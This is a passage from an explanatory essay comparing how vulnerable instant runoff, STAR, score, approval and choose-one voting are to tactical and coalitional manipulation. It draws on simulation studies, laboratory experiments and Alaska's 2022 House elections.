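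The model assumes that the strongest candidate always leads in both first choices and head-to-head contests, so a center squeeze, the case that troubles IRV's critics, almost never happens in a large electorate. The model explains why IRV is safe when one candidate is broadly ahead, but only data like those in the table can show how often real elections are like that.

### Later results, and what they leave out

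De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026) extend this work in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*. They study voters whose rankings are completely random, an assumption researchers often treat as a worst case, and prove that in large electorates of such voters IRV is open to manipulation almost exactly when there is no Super Condorcet Winner. If the winner's share of first choices is below average in some group of candidates, a small part of the coalition can get everyone outside the group eliminated first. The rest of the coalition then spread their votes so that each of the winner's rivals in the group finishes ahead of the winner.

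Under these conditions, the chance that a coalition can succeed is about 17% with three candidates, 35% with four, 50% with five and 96% with 14. In a top-two runoff, a coalition can almost always succeed once there are four or more candidates. IRV's advantage therefore shrinks as the field grows if no candidate is broadly ahead.

De Panafieu and colleagues treat these figures as a measure of regret after a sincere vote, not as forecasts of tactical voting, because thousands of voters would struggle to coordinate. In the 100-voter election, for example, R's supporters would see from the results that five of them could have stopped L.

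The other paper, Durand's *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026), applies the model with the reference ranking to all the standard ranked methods. Durand finds that IRV and its close variants have the lowest threshold for θ, at zero, while the threshold for one family of Condorcet methods is one-seventh. An appendix adds Bristow-Johnson's Bottom Two Runoff under another name, also with a threshold of one-seventh. In the Netflix data, IRV was manipulable in fewer than 12% of cases with any number of candidates from three to 11.

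A method can elect Condorcet winners without raising the threshold. The proof for Super Condorcet Winners also covers the method that Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman prefer, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the IRV winner if not. But unlike IRV, this method is vulnerable to burying in elections without a Super Condorcet Winner. In the 100-voter electorate, it elects M on sincere ballots. If 15 of L's supporters bury M by ranking R above M, R beats M by 51 to 49, no candidate wins every head-to-head contest, and the IRV count elects L.

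Neither paper can settle the argument over ranking versus scoring. De Panafieu and colleagues cover only IRV and the top-two runoff, and Durand leaves out approval voting, score voting and STAR because their ballots are not rankings.

### Is IRV too complicated to manipulate?

Supporters of IRV also argue that working out a tactical ballot may be too difficult. John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a single voter can elect a chosen candidate under IRV, even if the voter knows every other ballot. No known method therefore solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. According to Walsh's *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010), IRV is the only commonly used voting method with this property when every vote has equal weight.

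The result concerns the hardest cases and depends on the number of candidates growing without limit. Walsh describes an earlier algorithm whose running time grows with the number of voters times 1.62 to the power of the number of candidates. For ten candidates that power is only about 125, which a computer can handle easily.

Walsh also tested how hard it is in practice to find a successful tactical ballot, using random rankings, correlated rankings and samples from two real votes, one by scientists choosing a spacecraft trajectory and one by a faculty hiring committee. In almost every case, a computer could easily find such a ballot or prove that none existed, even with 128 candidates. With 128 candidates and 128 voters, the earlier algorithm took nearly two hours on average and Walsh's improved version about three minutes. The hard cases had many voters as well as many candidates, where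 a single voter had little chance of changing the result. Groups whose members all cast the same ballot were no harder to analyze, and larger groups made the problem easier.

In a small field, a person can check everything by hand. The method Green-Armytage uses is to list each order of elimination that would elect a given challenger, and ask whether the voters who prefer the challenger to the sincere winner could bring it about. With three candidates there are only two such orders for each challenger. For R to win the 100-voter election, the coalition would be the 49 voters who prefer R to L:

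- If M goes out first, R faces L and loses by 51 to 49.
- If L goes out first, M and R must each have at least L's 37 votes. M has 14 votes from outside the coalition and needs 23 more, while R needs all 37 from the coalition. That makes 60 votes, and the coalition has 49.

So no coalition can elect R, and the only successful tactic is the one that elects M.

Computational difficulty is therefore a weak defense against tactical voting in a city election with five candidates. Lack of information is a stronger defense, since all of these calculations start from a complete list of how everyone else will vote. Green-Armytage similarly argues that the more complex tactics need precise knowledge of other voters' preferences and precise coordination.

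Another worst-case result is less favorable to IRV. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures how much influence a voter can gain by misreporting a preference. In an IRV election with n voters, one tactical ballot can be worth as many as n − 1 honest votes. Like the hardness theorem, this result doesn't show what happens in a typical election.

### Winning strategies in real elections

The best evidence on how complicated IRV tactics are in practice comes from the 110 elections in *Simpler Than You Think*. For each losing candidate, the researchers found the fewest extra ballots needed to win, then checked whether those ballots all ranked the candidate first or whether some supported a rival to change the order of elimination.

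In the push-over electorate, L could win with 17 extra first choices, enough to overtake M in the final. L could also win with only three extra ballots ranking R first and L second, because they would eliminate M before the final. Helping R takes far fewer ballots, so this election would count as strategically complex.

In the real elections, among strategies that added up to 20% more ballots, adding first choices for a candidate was always the way to win with the fewest extra ballots. In the 52 Alaska contests, this held even when the researchers allowed the number of ballots to double. In 11 of the 54 New York primaries, an indirect strategy needed fewer ballots, but still more than 20% extra. The difference was usually small. In council District 18, for example, a losing candidate needed 27.9% more ballots by adding only first choices and 27.4% by also helping a rival. The difference was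 larger in District 23, where the figures were 27.0% and 20.3%.

These findings are good evidence that large opportunities for a push-over using few ballots are rare, but they do not cover every tactic, because the study adds ballots without changing existing ones. A candidate's current supporters already rank that candidate first, so a push-over could be open to them even where recruiting new supporters would take fewer ballots.

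The study also does not show how often voters would gain by abandoning a favorite. In the 100-voter electorate, M could win with ten extra first choices, which the researchers' method would class as a simple strategy of self-support. Five of R's supporters could get the same result by ranking M first, but for them this would be favorite betrayal.

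## How often a tactical ballot pays, and whether voters cast one

Every method in this debate sometimes rewards a tactical ballot, so the methods need to be compared on how often this happens and how much the voter gains. Researchers have counted the elections that a group could overturn by voting tactically, calculated what the deciding member of such a group gains or loses, and estimated what a single voter who is unsure of the result can expect to gain or lose. Their figures seem to disagree, mostly because they measure different things.

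### Elections that a group could overturn

Green-Armytage counted elections open to coalitional manipulation, meaning that a group could overturn the sincere result. The most realistic elections in the study come from the American National Election Studies, which ask people to rate politicians from 0 to 100. Green-Armytage took the ratings from 1968 to 2008 and treated every set of three to six politicians rated in the same presidential election year as a contest. This gave 931 contests with three candidates and 1,764 with six. A group could have overturned the following shares:

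| Method | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 5 candidates | 6 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 3% | 8% | 13% | 22% |
| Choose-one voting | 29% | 51% | 62% | 70% |
| Approval voting | 58% | 79% | 86% | 88% |
| Score voting | 59% | 81% | 89% | 93% |

IRV is the least vulnerable to tactical voting with every number of candidates tested, though its vulnerability rises sevenfold between three candidates and six. Score and approval voting are more vulnerable than the choose-one ballot they are meant to replace. Green-Armytage did not test STAR.

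A short calculation shows why score voting is so exposed. Suppose a share s of the voters prefer a challenger to the sincere winner. The rest score the winner higher than the challenger by an average of g, measured as a fraction of the scale. If the challenger's supporters give the challenger the top score and the winner zero, the challenger overtakes the winner when s > g × (1 − s), which is the same as

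s > g / (1 + g)

If g is 0.6, a group of 38% of voters is enough, as long as no third candidate then finishes ahead of the challenger. In the 100-voter electorate, the 63 voters who prefer M to L score M an average of 2.84 points higher, so g is 0.57 and the threshold is 36%. L's 37 supporters exceed that threshold, so they could elect L by lowering M's score to zero. Under IRV, a minority of that size can win only by changing the order of elimination.

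Under score voting, lowering the winner's score worked more often than raising the challenger's. In the three-candidate contests, giving the winner zero was enough by itself in 45% of cases, and giving the challenger the top score was enough in 22%. Under IRV, lowering the winner never works, and ranking the challenger first worked in 2%.

The results also depend on the simulated politics. When Green-Armytage placed voters and candidates on a single left-right line, a group could overturn 17% of three-candidate IRV elections and 73% of those with six. With four independent issues, the figures were 3% and 19%, close to those from the American ratings. A center squeeze is easier on a line, where a candidate can have close rivals on both sides. Score voting was more vulnerable than IRV in both settings, at 59% and 99% on the line and 47% and 92% with four issues. Other researchers have found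 broadly similar results. In Nicolaus Tideman's study, based on 87 elections, IRV was the least open to manipulation of the seven methods Green-Armytage lists, and score and approval voting were the most open.

Part of the gap comes from the definition of a sincere ballot. Green-Armytage defines sincere scores as those stretched to the full range, so a voter who changes 5, 2, 0 to 5, 1, 0 is voting tactically. A ranked ballot doesn't allow such a small departure from sincerity. For approval voting, Green-Armytage assumes that sincere voters approve of every candidate they like better than average, but notes that other assumptions are possible.

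An election also counts as open to manipulation even if other voters could respond and prevent it. R's supporters, for example, could stop L's supporters by giving M one more point each. Green-Armytage leaves to other research how likely voters are to use such opportunities and whether doing so would lead to worse winners.

### What the deciding voter gains

Wolk and colleagues use a measure called Pivotal Voter Strategic Incentive (PVSI), which takes account of the size of the gain and of tactics that backfire. For each simulated election, their program picks a group with a reason to use a certain tactic, such as the voters who prefer the runner-up to the winner. It changes their ballots one at a time, starting with the person who has the most to gain, and stops when the winner changes. The person whose ballot changed the winner is the pivotal voter, and the tactic's value in that election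 is

(u(new winner) − u(old winner)) / (u(favorite) − u(average candidate))

where u is how much the pivotal voter likes a candidate. If the winner never changes, the value is zero. PVSI is the average over all the elections. It would be 100% if the tactic always replaced an average candidate with the pivotal voter's favorite, and it is negative if the tactic does its users more harm than good.

The 100-voter electorate shows how this differs from counting elections that a group could overturn. Under IRV, five of R's supporters can elect M instead of L by ranking M first. They score L 0, M 2 and R 5, an average of 2.33, so the tactic's value is (2 − 0) / (5 − 2.33), or 75%.

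Under STAR, L's supporters can elect L by burying M, but only if at least 35 of them do it. The program would stop at the fifteenth such voter, whose ballot changes the winner from M to R. R is the group's last choice, so the tactic's value is (0 − 2) / (5 − 2.33), or −75%. By Green-Armytage's definition, a group could overturn this election's result under either method.

Wolk and colleagues ran 10,000 elections with six candidates and 101 voters, using their clustered electorates and polls with some error. The most rewarding tactic they found for each method was:

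| Method | Most rewarding tactic | PVSI |
|---|---|---|
| Choose-one voting | Favorite betrayal | 14% |
| Approval voting | Drawing the line between the two most popular candidates | 10% |
| Approval voting with a top-two runoff | – | 3% |
| IRV | Favorite betrayal | 3% |
| STAR | Exaggerating scores without changing their order | 2% |

Under STAR, favorite betrayal, burying and bullet voting all had clearly negative values. Under Smith/Minimax, a Condorcet method, no tactic helped the voters who used it, on average. As with VSE, the results stayed broadly similar when the researchers varied the simulations. The researchers did not test score voting.

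STAR's own advocates therefore find it only one point better than IRV, and even that lead is uncertain because the two figures have different baselines. Wolk and colleagues compared each tactic with the better of two basic ballots, an honest one and one that takes account of the polls. The honest ballot was better under IRV, but the poll-aware ballot was better under STAR. That STAR ballot already uses more 5s and 0s than an honest one, so the 2% figure for STAR leaves out whatever voters had already gained by exaggerating.

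They also left out tactics that matter to both sides of the comparison. They did not test the push-over, which is part of IRV's weakness. They tested burying only by having voters place a strong rival below candidates who seemed to have no chance. In FairVote's Macron example, voters instead give their points to serious contenders, which is riskier but can do more to keep Macron out of the runoff.

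In these simulations, under every method where the poll-aware ballot served voters better than the honest one, it also raised Voter Satisfaction Efficiency, meaning that voters tended to elect better winners. This bears on a question that Green-Armytage left open. In Shentrup's simulations, by contrast, exaggeration removed most of score voting's lead over IRV, perhaps because those voters had less useful information about the race.

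Under approval voting, the choose-one tactic of abandoning a favorite for a front-runner still had a value of 9.8%, almost as high as the 10.1% for the best approval tactic. Nobody needs to abandon their favorite, though, because approving of the favorite as well is always safe. Wolk and colleagues left the 9.8% out of their graphs because they worried that readers would take it as advice.

### What one uncertain voter can expect

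Real voters decide on their own, before they know how others have voted. The political scientists Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki studied voters in this position in a *Journal of Politics* article, which they summarize in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?* They used 160 election surveys with about 220,000 respondents. For each respondent, they found the ballot with the highest expected utility and calculated how much better it was than the sincere one. They repeated this with different assumptions about how well voters can predict the result and how many others vote tactically.

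When voters can predict the result fairly precisely and few others vote tactically, the average gain from a tactical ballot is about five times higher under choose-one voting than under IRV. The gap is even wider when predictions are less precise and tactical voting is more common. But Eggers and Nowacki also found that when predictions are precise and everyone else votes sincerely, more voters could gain from a tactical ballot under IRV than under choose-one voting, and many more in some electorates.

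These findings are consistent because the average gain is the share of voters who could gain multiplied by how much each would gain. If more voters could gain under IRV but the average is only a fifth as high, each must gain less than a fifth as much. A choose-one vote for a hopeless favorite has no effect on the contest between the leaders, so switching to one of them recovers the vote's full value. Under IRV, a ballot for a hopeless favorite usually passes to one of the leaders anyway, and a tactical ballot helps only if it changes who is eliminated.

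Eggers and Nowacki found that opportunities for tactical voting under IRV tend to disappear when other people vote tactically too. The 100-voter electorate illustrates a possible reason. Once five of R's supporters have ranked M first, M survives and beats L, so a sixth would gain nothing by doing the same. Under choose-one voting, by contrast, each supporter who leaves a trailing candidate makes that candidate look weaker and gives the others more reason to leave.

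*The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote in an Instant Runoff Voting Election* (Baltz, 2025) derives a formula for the chance that a single ballot changes the winner of an IRV election with any number of candidates. In simplified simulations, this chance was similar under IRV and choose-one voting, and Baltz suggests that the two may offer similar opportunities for casting a decisive tactical vote. This seems to conflict with Eggers and Nowacki's finding, but Baltz's formula compares casting a ballot with staying home, while Eggers and Nowacki compare the best ballot with the sincere one. A sincere ballot can also be decisive, and when it changes the result as the voter hoped, a tactical ballot would not have helped further.

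A decisive ballot can also be one the voter regrets. In a hypothetical Alaska election, Baltz gives Chris Bye and Nick Begich 30,000 first choices each, Sarah Palin 60,000 and Mary Peltola 120,000, and assumes that Bye loses all ties and Palin wins them. Palin wins this election. If one more voter ranks Bye first, Begich second and Palin third, Bye survives the first round by one vote and Begich is eliminated. Begich's votes pass to Bye, who then leads Palin by one vote, so Palin is eliminated and Peltola wins. The extra voter ranked Palin but not Peltola, and would have got a better result by not voting.

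### The figures side by side

| Method | Elections a group could overturn, six candidates (Green-Armytage) | PVSI of the most rewarding tactic, six candidates (Wolk and colleagues) | Average gain for one uncertain voter (Eggers and Nowacki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 22% | 3% | About a fifth of choose-one, or less |
| STAR | Not tested | 2% | Not tested |
| Score voting | 93% | Not tested | Not tested |
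| Approval voting | 88% | 10% | Not tested |
| Choose-one voting | 70% | 14% | Standard of comparison |

Green-Armytage's percentages are shares of elections, while those from Wolk and colleagues are average gains, so IRV's 22% and 3% do not conflict. An election counts toward the 22% even if the group would gain little, would need thousands of members to cooperate, or could easily make things worse by falling short.

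This also helps explain why approval voting looks worse than choose-one voting in Green-Armytage's figures but better in Wolk and colleagues' figures. A group can overturn an approval election more often, but it probably gains less when it does. Under choose-one voting, a tactical vote often replaces a candidate the voter dislikes with an acceptable one. Approval voters can already support every candidate they find acceptable, so their tactics more often decide between two candidates they like, or two they dislike.

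Green-Armytage's low figure for IRV is also compatible with Eggers and Nowacki's finding that many IRV voters stand to gain from a tactical ballot. Eggers and Nowacki look at voters before the election, when a small chance of a center squeeze can make a tactical ballot slightly better. Green-Armytage looks at complete sets of preferences, most of which produced no squeeze.

IRV does fairly well by all three measures. STAR's good result comes only from the measure its advocates used, and score voting's bad result comes only from the measure that penalizes exaggeration most. The evidence that IRV resists tactical voting is therefore broader than the evidence that STAR does, though none of it shows that STAR is worse.

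### Tactical voting in the laboratory

Researchers who pay participants in an experiment according to who wins know which candidate each person should prefer. Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, recruited 734 people in France and Canada. Five candidates stood on a line from 0 to 20, with A at 1, B at 6, C at 10, D at 14 and E at 19. Each participant was given a position on it and earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus their distance from the winner. Groups of 21 or about 63 voted four times in a row under each method and saw the results each time. Everyone used choose-one voting and a two-round runoff, 126 people also used approval voting, and 84 used IRV.

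Under choose-one voting, participants learned to abandon favorites who had no realistic chance of winning. A model in which people vote for the candidate closest to their own position correctly predicted 69% of votes in the first election but only 45% in the fourth. The accuracy of a model of tactical voting rose from 54% to 87% over the same elections.

Under approval voting, participants voted tactically from the start. Laslier's rule, that voters approve of everyone they prefer to the expected winner, predicted 87% of the marks and was about as accurate in the first election as in the last. Nearly all these ballots were sincere in Laslier's sense.

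IRV ballots were close to sincere by the researchers' standard, with participants ranking 91% of candidate pairs in their true order of preference. Van der Straeten and colleagues conclude that people vote tactically when the reasoning is simple and sincerely when it is too hard.

But the figure would still have been about 91% if nearly every participant had swapped their favorite and second choice. Five candidates make ten pairs, so a voter who makes that swap still has nine pairs, or 90%, in the right order.

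Dellis and Kröger (2024) noticed this too in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, and their experiment suggests that many people do make the swap. In Quebec City and Montreal, 104 participants voted in elections with three computerized voters, whose ballots they saw first. A participant earned 40 Canadian dollars if their first choice won, 30 for the second, 20 for the third and 10 for the fourth. Each person faced six situations, three of them with four candidates, under both IRV and the Borda count, a ranked method that gives points for each place. Everyone first had to pass a test on how the method worked.

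| Ballots on the first attempt | IRV | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible ballot | 35.4% | 49.2% |
| Sincere ranking | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| First and second choices swapped | 38.5% | 28.0% |

(The categories overlap, because a sincere or swapped ballot is sometimes the best one.)

Supporters of IRV are right that its tactics are hard to work out. Participants cast the ballots that were best in one situation almost as often (34.4% of the time) in situations where those ballots were not best. Among those who found the best IRV ballot on their first attempt, only 61% cast a best ballot when they faced the same situation again, compared with 92% under Borda. Participants also earned less under IRV, and would have earned more there by casting the same ballots as they did under Borda.

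But the difficulty did not lead most people to vote sincerely. In one situation, one computerized voter ranked B, A, C, two ranked C, A, B, and the participant's true order was A, B, C. A sincere IRV ballot gives A and B a one-in-four chance each of winning and C an even chance, for an average payoff of $27.50. Swapping A and B gives B and C even chances, for an average of $25. No other ballot had as high an average payoff as the sincere one, but only 22% of participants cast it, and 36% swapped A and B.

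Dellis and Kröger note that the swap resembles tactical voting in choose-one elections, where people abandon a weak favorite for a stronger second choice. Some participants may have brought this habit with them. The experiment probably exaggerates how common the swap would be in a public election, because any ballot could decide the result, all the other votes were known, and swapping was a best response in three of the six situations. With four voters, ties were also common. Still, the experiment shows that people who understand IRV and can see every other ballot sometimes vote tactically in ways that hurt them.

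Tactical voting did not lead to worse winners in the experiment by Van der Straeten and colleagues. C, the centrist and Condorcet winner, won 19 of the 24 approval elections, including all 12 in the third and fourth rounds of voting. C won none of the 16 IRV elections. When A and E were eliminated, their votes passed to B and D, and C, positioned between those two, was eliminated next.

Another group of participants might have saved C from elimination by ranking C first, but few had a good reason to try. For voters at position 14 or further right, C's payoff was exactly halfway between D's and B's. A voter at 14, for example, would earn 20 if D won, 16 if C won and 12 if B won. By the test in the previous section, these voters should abandon D only if D is more likely to lose to B than to beat B, and the design made B and D equally strong. IRV failed here because the setting almost guaranteed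 a center squeeze, so these results do not show how often one would happen elsewhere.

### Alaska votes again

Alaska's voters had an unusual chance to learn from a center squeeze. Peltola, Palin and Begich ran again on November 8, 2022, this time for a full term and with Bye also on the ballot. By then the August ballots were public, and *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* had shown in September that Begich would have beaten Peltola head-to-head. Republicans who mainly wanted to defeat Peltola therefore had a reason to consider ranking Begich first.

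They do not seem to have moved toward him. According to RCVis' *Alaska General Election for US Representative*, the first choices were:

| Candidate | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 (40.2%) | 128,755 (48.7%) |
| Palin | 58,973 (31.3%) | 68,330 (25.8%) |
| Begich | 53,810 (28.5%) | 62,505 (23.6%) |
| Bye | – | 4,999 (1.9%) |

Begich had 47.7% of the two Republicans' combined first choices in August and 47.8% in November. He was again eliminated before Palin, and Peltola won. These totals could mask voters moving in both directions, and many more people voted in November, but they show no sign of a concerted effort by Palin's supporters to save Begich from elimination. Ballotpedia (2022) reported that two leading Republicans had endorsed his opponents. Donald Trump endorsed Palin, and Alaska senator Lisa Murkowski endorsed Peltola.

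By November the tactic would almost certainly have failed. Begich trailed Peltola by 66,250 first choices, and only 73,329 voters had ranked Palin or Bye first. To beat Peltola one on one, Begich would have needed to lead her by about 90 percentage points among those voters, including those with no preference in the total. In August, he led her by 52 points among Palin's supporters. Peltola, whom IRV elected, had therefore very probably become the Condorcet winner.

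This makes the rerun a weak test of whether voters will use favorite betrayal when it works. Voters may not have noticed that it would have worked in August, or they may have seen that it no longer would. The change supports Eggers and Nowacki's emphasis on uncertainty. A Palin supporter with a record of every ballot from the statewide election twelve weeks earlier would have had good reason to think, wrongly, that Begich could beat Peltola in the rerun.

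### How many candidates approval voters mark

Approval elections are the only public American evidence on how voters use a cardinal ballot. Clelland collected the average number of approvals per voter in Fargo and St. Louis:

| Contest | Candidates | Average approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Fargo city commission, 2020 (two seats) | 7 | 2.3 |
| Fargo city commission, 2022 (two seats) | 15 | 3.1 |
| Fargo mayor, 2022 | 7 | 1.6 |
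| St. Louis mayoral primary, 2021 | 4 | 1.6 |
| St. Louis council primary, 2021 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Six St. Louis council primaries, 2021 | 3 | 1.1 or 1.2 |

If every voter marked at least one candidate, an average of 1.6 means that at least 40% marked only one. In the St. Louis council races with three candidates, at least 80% marked only one. Approval voting there worked much like a choose-one primary, although voters could have marked two candidates and two advanced from each contest.

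These averages do not show whether voters were being tactical, because the researchers who simulate approval ballots disagree about what an honest one looks like. Suppose a race has three candidates and voters' second choices are spread evenly between their first and last. Under Green-Armytage's rule, voters approve anyone they consider better than average, so half would honestly mark their second choice, for an average of 1.5 approvals. Under the rule Wolk and colleagues use for their simplest voters, a second choice must be more than three-quarters of the way from the last choice to the favorite, for an average of 1.25. St. Louis voters look quite tactical by the first rule and roughly honest by the second. They may also have approved few candidates because they knew little about the others in a council race.

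In the laboratory elections, where the researchers knew the participants' preferences, participants also approved of fewer candidates than was in their interest. Under Laslier's rule, they would have given 972 approvals in the cases where it made a clear prediction. They gave 878, leaving out 199 of those approvals and adding 105 others. If the same is true of real voters, a compromise candidate will do somewhat worse under approval voting than the theory of tactical voting predicts.

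There is much less evidence about how voters use STAR's longer scale when the result counts. Wolk and colleagues mention that Oregon Democrats used STAR in 2020 to elect presidential delegates from a large field, but they do not report how voters spread their scores. The most useful figure would be the share of voters who gave a second choice at least one star, because Clelland's prediction that Begich would have won under STAR depends on it.
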